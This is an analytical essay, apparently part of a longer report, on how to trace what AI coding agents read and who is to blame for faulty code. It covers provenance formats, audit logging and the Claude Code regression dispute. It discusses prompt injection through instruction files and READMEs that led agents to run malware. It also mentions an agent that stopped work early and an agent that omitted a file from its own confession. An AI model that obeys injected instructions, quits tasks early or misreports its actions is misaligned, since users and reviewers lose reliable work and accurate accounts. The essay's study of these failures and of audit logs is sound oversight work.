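The project's history can link a hash to whoever committed that version, as with the outdated page in the password-reset example. *GHAgentFiles*, by Cardoen, Mens and Decan, describes a dataset of 401,873 revisions of agent files from 27,717 GitHub repositories. The dataset includes each revision's content hash, author, committer and dates, which is enough for that lookup.

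The name on a commit is only a starting point, because people can commit under any name they like unless the project requires signatures. Ghimire and Damian found visible traces of an AI agent in the first commit of about a quarter of the files they studied, so the next question may be what that earlier agent had read.

### How the fault might divide

In the NVIDIA scenario, most of the blame belongs to the library's author, who wrote the instructions and tried to hide their effect. Without a record of what the agent read, the evidence would point to the developer. If an attacker had taken over an honest author's account, that author would be responsible only for how well they had protected the account.

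The developer's share of responsibility depends on what they could have known. NVIDIA advises developers to pin each library to an exact version and to scan for malicious packages. Both are sensible, but Forever reports that the campaign behind the package it describes went unnoticed for about two years, and a scan for known threats would probably have passed the package. A developer who merged the change after reading only the AI-written summary would be easier to fault.

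It is less clear that anyone should be blamed for missing the malicious instructions themselves. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which 15 people each reviewed three README files for anything unusual, and none identified the malicious instructions. The group was small, and an instruction file might get closer attention than a README, but the result gives little reason to expect a busy reviewer to catch such instructions.

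According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, Forever's researchers think the vendors have nothing to patch, because the agents follow instruction files by design. That may mean there is no bug, but the vendors still chose the design. Claude Code already asks for approval the first time a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working folder, because other people can commit files to a shared project. A harness could also ask for approval when an instruction file appears in the middle of a task or is missing from the project's history.

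Such a warning would have drawbacks, because many developers keep private, uncommitted instructions on purpose, and people who see the same prompt every day soon approve it without reading. OpenAI could reasonably have decided in 2025 that the drawbacks of the warning outweighed its benefits. That decision would be harder to defend after an attack that did not need a compromised library.

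## Two disputes over what Claude Code read

A harness can also help a developer catch a bad read without asking for approval, by printing the name of each file as the agent opens it. Claude Code did this until early 2026, when version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count such as "Read 3 files." In February, developers complained about the change on GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News. In April, a senior director at the chip company AMD published evidence that Claude Code had started to read much less code before changing it. The evidence came from session transcripts that Claude Code had stored on a user's own machine.

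### File names or a count

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, defended the change on Hacker News. He wrote that when Anthropic released Claude Code, its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 a newer model often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes days, and made many more tool calls. He argued that printing all of them could overwhelm people, especially in a terminal, which has one font size and may draw text slowly. Anthropic wanted a simple default that let users see the details with a keystroke. Its staff used the new display for more than a month before the release, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it. He gave no figures, and satisfied users rarely post about a display, so it is hard to tell how many people missed the file names.

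Many of those who did miss the file names had used them to stop the agent early. One chief technology officer, replying to Cherny, wrote that a word like "payment" can appear in several unrelated parts of a company's code, and that at least once a day the model went into the wrong one. The officer wanted to see the names for the first three seconds, check that the agent was in the right place, and move on to another task. Other developers watched for missing context. One would interrupt to add a detail the agent lacked, which saved thousands of tokens. Another pressed Escape when the agent began searching a large folder tree for a fact that compaction had removed, because telling it was quicker.

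A count does not help with any of this. One critic suggested that Claude Code might as well show a spinner. Cherny answered that Anthropic did not want to hide everything and that models were not yet good enough to justify hiding more.

The change was worse for a developer who used a screen reader, software that speaks the text on the screen. Sighted users can skip lines they don't need, but this developer had to listen to every line in order. The file names had been a short, useful summary. Without them, the developer had to choose between a bare number and verbose mode, which at the time also included the agent's reasoning, its subagents' transcripts and whole files. The developer asked for a single on/off setting for file names.

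As a compromise, Anthropic changed verbose mode to show file paths and search patterns but not the reasoning, which users could still open with Ctrl+O. Users could turn verbose mode on permanently in the settings, and Cherny promised to remove the full subagent output from it in the next release. Because the name stayed the same, some people kept objecting to the old verbose mode, and Cherny conceded that Anthropic "probably should have renamed it." One developer, whose scripts saved verbose output as a log, objected that the change would alter the log's contents.

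The compromise gave most critics what they had asked for, but the default display still showed a count. The display may well have changed since February, because Anthropic updates Claude Code often. Anthropic's changelog (2026) has entries for seven days between October 30 and November 10. The sample session in its documentation shows file names, but it may not match every version. To find out what a developer saw on a particular day, an investigator would need the version of Claude Code and the developer's display setting as well as the list of reads.

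### Blame for a read that never appeared on screen

In the password-reset example, a developer who saw the name docs/reset-flow.md might have remembered that the page was out of date, but the harness showed only "Read 2 files". It would be unfair to blame a developer for not questioning a file whose name the harness never showed them. The transcript included the name, but people usually open a transcript only after something has gone wrong.

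Verbose mode weakens this defense for a developer who knew about it, but most people keep the default. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic wrote that after it lowered a different setting in March, it added startup notices and a selector so that users could change it back, and that most kept the new default. A vendor that hides file names by default should therefore expect most users not to see them. An employer that wants its developers to watch what the agent reads should at least tell them to turn the names on.

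Showing the file names doesn't make the developer responsible for everything in the files, either. Cherny was right that nobody can follow every tool call in a session that lasts for hours. A file's name also doesn't show what is in it, so an AGENTS.md looks the same on screen after someone has tampered with it. It is reasonable to expect a developer to notice in the first few seconds that the agent is in the wrong folder, but much less reasonable to expect them to catch an outdated sentence in a file the agent opens an hour later.

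### Counting reads per edit

Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director, filed her complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page on April 2, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She wrote that Claude had regressed until it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering," as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). According to TechRadar, she added that every senior engineer on her team had similar stories. The attached analysis covered 6,852 session transcripts and 234,760 tool calls. Its best-known finding was that Claude read 2.0 files per edit, down from 6.6.

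The logs belonged to Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on an open-source compiler, though much of the coverage described them as hers. The data therefore describes one very heavy user on four projects. Vanik published the text under his username, benvanik (2026), as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote it from his logs, an irony that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* pointed out. The text ends with a first-person note in which Claude asks for its "ability to think" back, which is no better as evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession. The counts are more useful, because anyone with the transcripts can repeat them.

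To get the ratio, a script counts the calls to the file-reading tool in the transcripts and divides by the calls to the editing tool. Here is an invented session:

| Step | Tool call | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read auth/tokens.py | Read |
| 2 | Search for "reset" | Neither |
| 3 | Read auth/mail.py | Read |
| 4 | `cat docs/reset-flow.md` in the shell | Neither |
| 5 | Edit auth/tokens.py | Edit |
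| 6 | Read tests/test_tokens.py | Read |
| 7 | Edit auth/tokens.py | Edit |
| 8 | Edit auth/routes.py | Edit, with no earlier read |

There are three reads and three edits:

reads per edit = 3 ÷ 3 = 1.0.

The ratio depends on choices that have little to do with how careful the agent was. If the script also counted the `cat` command, it would be 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3. If the agent had made its two changes to auth/tokens.py in a single edit, the ratio would be 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

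Vanik's figures appear to pool all the sessions in a period. From March 8 to 23, for example, 31.0% of tool calls were reads and 15.4% were edits, or about 2.0 reads per edit. Sessions with many edits therefore count for more.

Vanik did not state whether he counted files read through shell commands, which could be a serious gap. In a collection of Claude and Codex sessions, SyFI TraceLab classed 423,280 of 743,819 tool calls, or 56.9%, as shell commands. Many of those would have run tests or builds, but some would have printed files. If Claude had begun opening more files with `cat` and Vanik did not count those commands, his ratio would have fallen even if Claude was reading just as much.

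A logged read can also contain less than it appears to. According to Anthropic, until November 3, 2026, a repeated read of an unchanged file could return a short notice instead of the contents. Anyone counting reads in older transcripts should check what each one returned.

### What else changed in the logs

The ratio was one of several measures that got worse together:

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
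|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Whole-file rewrites also rose from 4.9% to 10.0% of Claude's changes between the first period and the last. Claude increasingly broke the naming and cleanup rules in a CLAUDE.md of more than 5,000 words, even though the rules were in its context.

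Another count came from a hook that Vanik wrote to catch phrases such as "good stopping point" and force Claude to keep working. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. The lack of earlier firings is weak evidence, because Vanik wrote the hook in response to this behavior and added each phrase after an incident. A fair comparison would search the January and February transcripts for the same phrases, and he did not say he had done this.

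The figures for unread edits have a similar problem because they cover only Claude's "recent tool history." Claude Code has required some models to read a file before editing it, so Claude had probably read some of the files counted as unread, either earlier or through the shell.

The comparison period also had far fewer edits. Vanik counted 72 unread edits in the good fortnight, 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits. The same calculation gives about 14,900 for March 8 to 23. He had gone from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, spread over ten projects, so some of the fall in reads per edit may reflect different work. Reads per edit also fell within the good period, from 21.8 in the first few days to 6.3 the next week and 5.2 the week after.

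I would still expect some real change behind these numbers, since the fall is large and the ratio stayed low for weeks.

The measures moved together, and one of them, the interruptions, records Vanik's actions rather than Claude's. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently for him in March than in early February, but they can't show why.

### Cherny's reply

Laurenzo and Vanik blamed a cut in the model's reasoning, the text it generates before it acts. Claude Code had begun leaving that text out of local transcripts on March 5, and by March 12 the transcripts included none of it. Vanik argued that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load and had hidden the text so that nobody would notice.

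Cherny replied on April 6 that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning only from the user's view, to reduce delays, and that the model was still producing it. He wrote that the reasoning would be missing from local transcripts and that this was "likely influencing the analysis." That is a fair warning about any conclusion drawn from the missing reasoning, but it does not affect the read counts, because the transcripts still contained the tool calls.

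It also doesn't fully answer the claim about reasoning. Each block of reasoning has a signature, a coded string that stayed in the transcript after the text was gone. In 7,146 blocks that still had both, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971. Vanik used the signatures to estimate that the median block had shrunk by about 67% by late February, before Anthropic hid any of the text. The estimate is less certain for the weeks after March 12, when there was no text left to check it against.

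Cherny offered two explanations for the February drop. On February 9, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made "adaptive thinking" the default, letting the model decide how long to reason. On March 3, it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. Users could reverse both changes. Vanik answered in the Hacker News thread that he was already using maximum effort with adaptive thinking off, but he did not say when he had chosen those settings. The March change came too late to explain a drop in February.

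Cherny later examined five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all used high effort. He wrote that Claude had produced no reasoning at all where it made up details, such as a version number, and was correct where it had reasoned at length. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off, but the user reported similar results after doing so. Five transcripts are too few to settle whether the missing reasoning caused the errors, but Cherny's review shows that Anthropic could look up how much the model had reasoned at each step, which a customer with only the local files could not.

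The missing reasoning also matters for read records, because the harness normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with the files it has read. A local transcript can therefore contain every file the agent opened and still be an incomplete copy of its context.

### The postmortem and the dates

On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. The first was the lower default effort, which it dated to March 4 and called "the wrong tradeoff." The second, on March 26, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so Claude had less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The third, on April 16, was a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls.

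| Date in 2026 | Event | In the postmortem? | Vanik's reads per edit that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Vanik's surviving logs begin | – | 21.8 |
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | No | 5.2 |
| February 16 | The ratio falls sharply | – | 2.8 |
| March 4 | Default effort drops to medium | Yes | 2.5 |
| March 26 | The reasoning bug starts | Yes | 2.0 |
| April 1–2 | Vanik's logs end and Laurenzo files her complaint | – | 1.6 |
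| April 7 | Default effort returns to high | Yes | No data |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the reasoning bug | Yes | No data |
| April 16–20 | Anthropic adds the word limit, then removes it | Yes | No data |

Most of the fall came about two weeks before the earliest cause in the postmortem. The word limit came two weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, so it can't have caused anything the complaint described. The reasoning bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and Anthropic wrote that a separate change to how it displayed reasoning had suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions. The effort setting may have made things worse in March, but not if Vanik was already overriding it.

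Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the fault was in the harness, not the models. The postmortem supports this for March and April, but it does not explain Vanik's February figures or confirm the theory that Anthropic was rationing reasoning by load. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the servers running them were unaffected. It did admit to lowering the default amount of reasoning, so Laurenzo and Vanik were right that less reasoning could hurt the work.

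Other factors could explain the February change. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that month, so Vanik's earliest sessions must have used an older model, which may have read more before editing. Adaptive thinking also fits the dates well, and the postmortem leaves it out even though Cherny had raised it twice. Vanik's growing workload fits the dates too. Splitting the counts by model and project would have helped separate these explanations, and running the same tasks under the old and new settings would have helped more.

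Anthropic did run that kind of test on the word limit. It removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and found that the limit had lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3%. Users could not have done this from their transcripts, because the limit was in Anthropic's own instructions. The reasoning bug would have been just as hard for them to find. Claude Code sent a setting with each request that made the server discard earlier reasoning, so a transcript could contain the whole session even though the model received only part of it.

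### Faults that users had blamed on themselves

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, before the postmortem, Anthropic had implied users were largely to blame. One engineer wrote on X that the experience could "make you start questioning the quality of your own work." A developer on Hacker News lost about a day's work before finding out that the default effort had changed. Fortune (2026) reported complaints that Anthropic had not highlighted the change, but Cherny wrote that a dialog had announced it. A record of what Claude Code read can't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't show which notices appeared on a user's screen.

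Stored transcripts gave customers firmer evidence than their own impressions. They made the complaints much harder to dismiss as bad prompting, though they identified none of the three causes by themselves. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company later said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had helped find them. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary written soon after Cherny's reply, overstates the value of the logs when it argues that a readable local log is the only real means of holding a vendor to account afterwards.

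The same logs can also count against the customer. Vanik typed 5,608 prompts in February and 5,701 in March, which supports his view that his own effort had not slipped. But his records show how many agents he was running at once, and that his team had merged 191,000 lines in one weekend, more than anyone could review closely. A commenter in the Hacker News thread noted that the team now had to recheck a month and a half of shipped work. Whoever approved that code is responsible for the review, even though Anthropic is responsible for its defaults and its bug.

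A falling average also can't establish who is to blame for any one flaw. If a team found a security hole in code that Claude wrote in March, Vanik's ratio would make it more plausible that Claude had skipped a relevant file, but only the transcript of that session could show whether it had.

Many users no longer have that transcript. Claude Code deletes old ones after a set period, which Vanik said was 20 days by default, and he advised people to raise it to 365. He had lost his own logs from January, the month he remembered as normal, so he had only two weeks of good sessions to compare with the rest. Anthropic sets that default and decides what goes into the transcript.

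## Linking a commit to the session that produced it

A saved transcript helps explain a faulty line of code only if someone can tell which session produced that line. A developer may run ten sessions in a day, and a colleague may find the fault months later. Since early 2026, several companies have offered ways to link code to the session that produced it.

### What Git records

Git keeps a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit contains a snapshot of the files, an author and a committer, the dates, a message and the hash of the commit before it. The command `git blame` prints each line of a file with the commit that last changed it and that commit's author and date.

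In the password-reset example, `git blame` would print the developer's name next to the line that creates the token. Running it on docs/reset-flow.md would print the name of whoever wrote that reset tokens never expire. Git has no record connecting the two lines, because it stores changes but not what anyone read before making them. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) describes the same gap in pull requests, which show the result of an agent's work but not which files the agent opened or how it responded to failing tests. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out that `git blame` can't even show whether a person, an AI or both changed a line.

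Some tools fill part of the gap with a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message that software can parse. The best known is "Co-Authored-By," which many agents use to credit themselves. Trailers can be wrong. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that Microsoft's code editor added a Copilot credit even for developers who had switched off its AI features. Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft developer behind the change, admitted the mistake and promised to revert the default. Anyone who relied on those trailers could have attributed a bug written by a person to an agent.

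### The fields of Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from January numbered 0.1.0, defines a common format for recording which parts of a program came from AI. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by another maker of coding agents, lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules and Amp among its supporters. A record for the password-reset example might look like this, supposing that the agent put the new endpoint in lines 88 to 121 of auth/routes.py:

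```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7d3f0c52-8a1e-4b67-9c24-51e0a6f2b8d3",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-09T10:21:30Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "c41d9e7a0b3f58264ce1d7a98f05b2e6437ac91d"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "3.2.0" },
  "files": [
    {
      "path": "auth/routes.py",
      "conversations": [
        {
          "url": "urn:example:session-8841",
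          "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
          "ranges": [
            {
              "start_line": 88,
              "end_line": 121,
              "content_hash": "murmur3:4be07c19"
            }
          ],
          "related": [
            { "type": "prompt", "url": "urn:example:prompt-1" }
          ]
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

In a real record, the two `url` fields would normally hold web addresses.

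| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | The format's version, a unique code for the record, and the time of recording | Yes |
| `vcs` | The version control system and the commit | No |
| `tool` | The agent program and its version | No |
| `files` | Each file's path and the conversations that contributed to it | Yes |
| `url` | Where to look up the conversation | No |
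| `ranges` | The first and last line of each block that the conversation produced | Yes |
| `contributor` | Human, AI, mixed or unknown, and the model's name | No |
| `content_hash` | A hash of the block, for finding it after it moves | No |
| `related` | Links to other material, such as the prompt | No |
| `metadata` | Anything else a vendor wants to add | No |

The `contributor` field can show that a human wrote a line, but it has no place for the person's name, which an investigator has to get from Git. The type "mixed" covers AI code whether a developer renamed one variable or rewrote almost all of it. If one agent hands its work to another, a tool can set a different contributor for a single block.

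The format requires so little that a valid record can be nearly useless to an investigator. Cursor's own minimal example contains a file path, the type "ai" and a range of lines, with no commit, model or conversation. The link to the context behind the code is an optional field, although Cognition wrote that a project with these traces "will always be able to link back to the context that created it." The schema also accepts only two-part version numbers such as 0.1, while Cursor's examples use 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject them.

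No field lists what the agent read. The `url` may lead to a transcript that does, and since `related` accepts any type of link, a tool could put a document's address there. The format has no standard place for the time of the read or the lines read. Cursor's sample program runs when a file changes, so opening a document does not trigger it.

Cursor lists four things the format does not try to do: track legal ownership or copyright, identify the training data behind an output, judge the quality of the code, or require a particular interface. The files an agent reads during a session are not on the list, possibly because Cursor was trying to answer a different question, whether a person or an AI wrote each line.

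### From a line back to its record

Cursor gives a procedure for looking up a line of code. The investigator runs `git blame` to find the commit that last touched the line, finds the trace for that commit and file, and then looks for the range that contains the line.

The last step is easy to get wrong, because a trace uses the line numbers from the time of the commit. Suppose the faulty line was line 115, and a colleague has since added 12 lines at the top of the file:

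115 + 12 = 127.

Line 127 is outside the recorded range of 88 to 121, so an investigator who looked up that number would wrongly conclude that no AI was involved. `git blame -n` prints the line's original number, which is the one to look up. If a later commit reformatted the line, `git blame` stops at that commit, and the investigator has to repeat the search on the version before it.

Rebasing is harder to deal with. Rebasing a branch copies its commits onto a newer starting point, and each copy gets a new hash because the hash depends on the commit before it. The trace still holds the old hash. Many teams also squash a branch into a single commit when they merge it, which has the same effect. Cursor leaves open how to handle these cases and says it expects "different implementations in open source."

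Agent Trace offers partial remedies. It accepts change identifiers from Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, which stay the same through a rebase. In Git, a tool could search for the block's content hash, but that stops working as soon as someone edits a line in the block. A trace also can't be part of the commit it describes, because adding the commit's hash to the commit's contents would change the hash. Tools therefore have to store traces elsewhere, such as in a database or Git's separate notes. Cursor doesn't prescribe a place, so a team that moves its code to a new host could easily leave the traces behind.

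### GitHub's link to the session log

GitHub uses a simpler link for Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers and submits changes as pull requests. In March 2026, GitHub began adding an Agent-Logs-Url trailer with the address of the session log to the agent's commits. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, Copilot is the author of each commit and the person who assigned the task is the co-author.

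`git blame` prints only the author. If the developer in the password-reset example had used an agent on their own computer and committed the result, their name would normally appear beside the faulty line. With the cloud agent, Copilot's name would appear there, and a reader would have to open the full commit message to find the developer. The developer would have done much the same thing in both cases, so the printed name is a poor guide to responsibility.

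According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log shows Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the project, make changes and check them. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 of these sessions from 40,565 public repositories. Each full log contained the prompt, the reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result, so it included the text of the files the agent opened. GitHub's website shows only an abridged version, and a reviewer who clicks the link is unlikely to know about the undocumented interface that Richards and colleagues used to get the full logs. The researchers warn that instruction files are often missing from the session's own entry. Their text may appear elsewhere in the log, such as in a prompt, but can be hard to extract reliably.

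One log may not be enough to explain a line of code, because a developer can send the cloud agent back to the same task several times, and each request starts a new session. Richards and colleagues show an example from a Microsoft project in which one session responded to a review comment and the next resolved a merge conflict. If the agent had rewritten a line while resolving the conflict, the trailer would lead to the second session's log, even though the agent might have made the decision behind that line in the first.

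Anyone with access to the repository can open a cloud session's log, so logs from public projects are open to everyone. Users can archive these sessions but not delete them. GitHub calls the link "permanent," and jorgebalderas (2025) writes in a Microsoft post, *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, that the logs are kept for the life of the account. GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would keep Copilot chats on its website for the same period, up from 28 days. A commit is still more durable than a log that lasts as long as an account, because every copy of the project contains the full history. Someone who receives the code without access to the repository will have the link but can't open it.

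Roughly 11,000 sessions, just under 2% of the total, already have empty logs. This estimate is based on the 28,487,431 tool calls that Richards and colleagues counted, an average of 45.6 for each session whose log had any entries, which implies about 625,000 sessions with entries. Some of the sessions with empty logs may have failed before the agent did anything.

Sessions on a developer's own computer are more private, because GitHub does not share them by default and the developer can delete them. If the developer shares one, colleagues see its prompts, responses and file changes. GitHub's description doesn't mention files that the agent only read. GitHub now also lets some enterprise customers collect prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot programs (*Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026).

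Claude Code adds a similar trailer, Claude-Session, when it commits from the cloud or through Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device. The German article *Claude Code schreibt Session-Links in Commits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned this on by default and that users objected on GitHub. An Anthropic employee answered that it affected only those two kinds of session and that users could switch it off. Some users replied that nearly all their sessions now counted as remote. Anthropic's documentation did not state whether Remote Control starts automatically, so Cornelißen checked three of the publication's repositories and found 16 commits with the trailer in one, four in another and none in the third. Nobody there had turned it on or noticed it.

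Turning off the trailer affects only future commits. Removing old links means rewriting the project's history, which is difficult once other people have copies. One developer had to create a second account to find out whether a stranger could open the linked session. The objections are reasonable, because a developer who doesn't know about a link can't judge whether to publish it. But the trailer is the easiest way for an investigator to find the right transcript, and a company that wants to be able to do this would do better to choose the setting deliberately than to turn it off everywhere.

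### Code that resembles public code

According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, when the agent produces code that matches code in a public GitHub repository, the session log highlights the match and links to the original so that users can check its license. These links are easy to mistake for sources that the agent read. Organizations can set Copilot to block matching suggestions, but the coding agent can only highlight them.

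An agent's code may match existing code because the model learned it in training, because the agent opened the original during the session, or because the code is so common that many people have written it independently. If the agent opened the original, the log should contain the command or web request that fetched it. An agent can also read a page and write something that looks quite different, so the absence of a match proves little about what it read.

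If Copilot flagged the token code in the password-reset example as matching a public project, a reviewer could check the tool calls before concluding that the agent had copied the flaw from there. If the calls showed no visit to that project, the match would be relevant only to licensing.

### Transcripts kept in the repository

Entire, an open-source tool, saves the transcript in the project's own Git repository, so it does not depend on the vendor's link. It runs hooks in the agent and in Git. When the developer commits, it copies the transcript, the prompts and a list of changed files to a separate branch, `entire/checkpoints/v1`. It also adds a trailer to the commit, which Entire's *Checkpoints* shows as `Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7`.

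That code is independent of the commit's hash, so it can survive a rebase or a squash, the cases that Cursor left open (Scarlett, 2026, *The Entire CLI*). An experimental command, `entire why`, takes a file and line number and finds the prompt and session that produced that line. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* makes similar promises for a tool that links each AI-written line to its agent, model and prompt. Git AI is now part of OpenAI, one of the vendors whose agents it tracks.

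When Entire indexes a Claude Code session, it extracts the modified files, prompts, token counts and a summary from the transcript (Danjou, *How Entire Works Under the Hood*). The transcript also records what the agent read, but someone has to search for it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions that developers had published through Entire. File-reading tools made up 14.7% of the tool calls, and shell commands for handling files, such as `cat` and `ls`, another 12.3%, so the search has to cover both.

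A link doesn't always lead to a single session, because several sessions can contribute to the same commit. One session can also produce many commits. Baumann and colleagues could match sessions to committed lines unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases. When the match is unclear, an investigator would have to read every session attached to the commit.

Storing the transcript in the repository removes the risk that a vendor will delete it but increases the risk of a leak. Entire pushes the transcript branch automatically whenever the developer pushes code, and anyone can read it if the repository is public. Entire removes the passwords and keys it detects but describes this as "best-effort," so it could miss a token like the one at PocketOS. A team can send the transcripts to a separate private repository instead. Entire ignores that setting when a contributor seems to have inherited it by copying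 the project. Otherwise, the contributor's sessions would go to the original team.

SpecStory, another tool, saves chats as text files in a folder inside the project. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of failures in real sessions, found 14,789 of these files in 1,441 repositories. Because the files are in the project, a later agent might read them and repeat an old mistake.

Cognition defends linking to transcripts because they can be too long to store with the code, and because leaving them out helps keep personal information out of the traces. However, a link leaves the customer dependent on the vendor's retention rules, which may be hard to find. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a Cursor customer who found no stated retention period and no way to delete sessions asks how long the company keeps them.

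### Adding the reads to the record

A short list of reads would avoid much of this trade-off. Agent Trace's `metadata` field accepts any content, so a harness could add the list to the password-reset record without breaking the format:

```json
"metadata": {
  "com.example.agent": {
    "conversation": "urn:example:session-8841",
    "reads": [
      {
        "time": "2026-06-09T10:14:02Z",
        "path": "AGENTS.md",
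        "content_hash": "5c1e9a7",
        "start_line": 1,
        "end_line": 48
      },
      {
        "time": "2026-06-09T10:14:52Z",
        "path": "auth/tokens.py",
        "content_hash": "b72d05f",
        "start_line": 1,
        "end_line": 140
      },
      {
        "time": "2026-06-09T10:15:06Z",
        "path": "docs/reset-flow.md",
        "content_hash": "2ad84e1",
        "start_line": 1,
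        "end_line": 37
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The list includes the conversation because `metadata` belongs to the whole record, which may cover several conversations. It omits the developer's prompt and the search for "reset" because neither has a single path. A complete list would need entries for them and for any compaction.

The record can identify the exact text without storing it. If the harness uses the hash that Git computes for a file's contents, `git show 2ad84e1` prints the page as it was at 10:15, provided someone committed that version.

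| A reviewer's question | Plain record | Record with reads |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI write this line? | Yes | Yes |
| Had the agent opened docs/reset-flow.md? | Only by following the link, if it still works | Yes, lines 1–37 at 10:15:06 |
| Which version of the page? | Only if the transcript preserves the text | 2ad84e1 |
| Which other commits came from sessions that read this version? | Only by opening every session | A search for the hash finds them |
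| Did line 22 cause the flaw? | Unknown | Unknown |

The search across commits may be the most useful addition. Once someone notices that a page is wrong, the team can find every change an agent made after reading it and check those changes first.

A list of the files the agent read would be small. About 77% of the tool calls that Richards and colleagues counted were file operations or shell commands, or about 35 per session (45.6 × 0.77). Even if all of them were reads, list entries of about 160 bytes each would total less than 6 KB, while the full logs in the same dataset average about 99 KB per session. File paths can reveal something about a private project, but far less than a transcript does.

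agentdiff, an open-source tool, already comes close. It writes signed records in the Agent Trace format and can add a list called `files_read`. The list contains only paths, with no hashes, lines or times, and the agent supplies it by calling a tool to describe its own work. An agent could leave out a file, as the PocketOS agent did in its confession. For Claude Code, agentdiff's automatic capture runs only after edits, so it wouldn't notice the omission.

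A hash alone can't restore a web page or an uncommitted file, so the harness would have to save the text, and the team would again have to decide who could read it.

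## Logging file reads across a company's machines

A company with hundreds of developers can't easily find out which of its agents opened a certain file last month, because the transcripts are scattered across laptops. Elastic, which makes search and security software, had this problem after giving hundreds of its developers an agent that could run shell commands, edit files and call MCP servers. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the log it built in 2026. Cursor's hooks run a script of about 280 lines that records each tool call, and a program already on employees' machines sends the records to a central database. In the two months after the May rollout, the log collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 people.

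Cursor did not offer a ready-made log of this kind. According to a request on its forum, *Platform-level audit trail for agent tool call proposals and user approval decisions*, the audit log for enterprise customers covers logins, role changes and team settings but not what agents do.

### One read, from hook to search

When an agent reaches a point that has a hook, Cursor runs the hook's program and passes it a description of the event in JSON, a structured text format. Before a shell command, an MCP call, a file read or the start of a subagent, Cursor also waits for the program to allow or block the action. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the description of a file read includes the file's path and text, the user's email address and an identifier for the conversation.

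Suppose the developer in the password-reset example works at a company with Elastic's setup. At 10:14:52 the agent asks to open auth/tokens.py with its file-read tool. Cursor pauses the read and starts the script, which replies "allow" before doing anything else. The script then picks out the fields that people are likely to search for and adds a line to that day's log file on the laptop. With some fields left out, the line might look like this:

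```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-06-09T10:14:52Z",
  "user": "dev",
  "email": "dev@example.com",
  "host": "laptop-17",
  "agent": "cursor",
  "session_id": "session-8841",
  "hook_event_name": "beforeReadFile",
  "file_path": "/Users/dev/shop/auth/tokens.py",
  "command": null
}
```

The Elastic Agent, a program that collects logs from each machine, sends the line to the central database. An investigator can then list every recorded read of the file:

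```
FROM logs-ai_hooks-*
| WHERE ai_hooks.file_path LIKE "*auth/tokens.py"
| KEEP @timestamp, ai_hooks.user, ai_hooks.host, ai_hooks.session_id
| SORT @timestamp DESC
```

The hook that logs a file read runs before the read happens, so a second hook, which runs after any tool succeeds, adds a line confirming the read. When an investigator searches the log, the database returns at most 1,000 rows unless the investigator raises the limit, so a result of exactly 1,000 rows is probably incomplete.

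### Four reads for every shell command

Elastic found that its agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. Its staff had expected shell commands to be the most common action.

The figure of 13 million does not mean 13 million separate actions, since one successful read normally produces two lines and one successful shell command produces three. This affects the ratio as well. Elastic's published query counts lines, and if every line included the tool's name, a ratio of four to one in lines would be six to one in actions:

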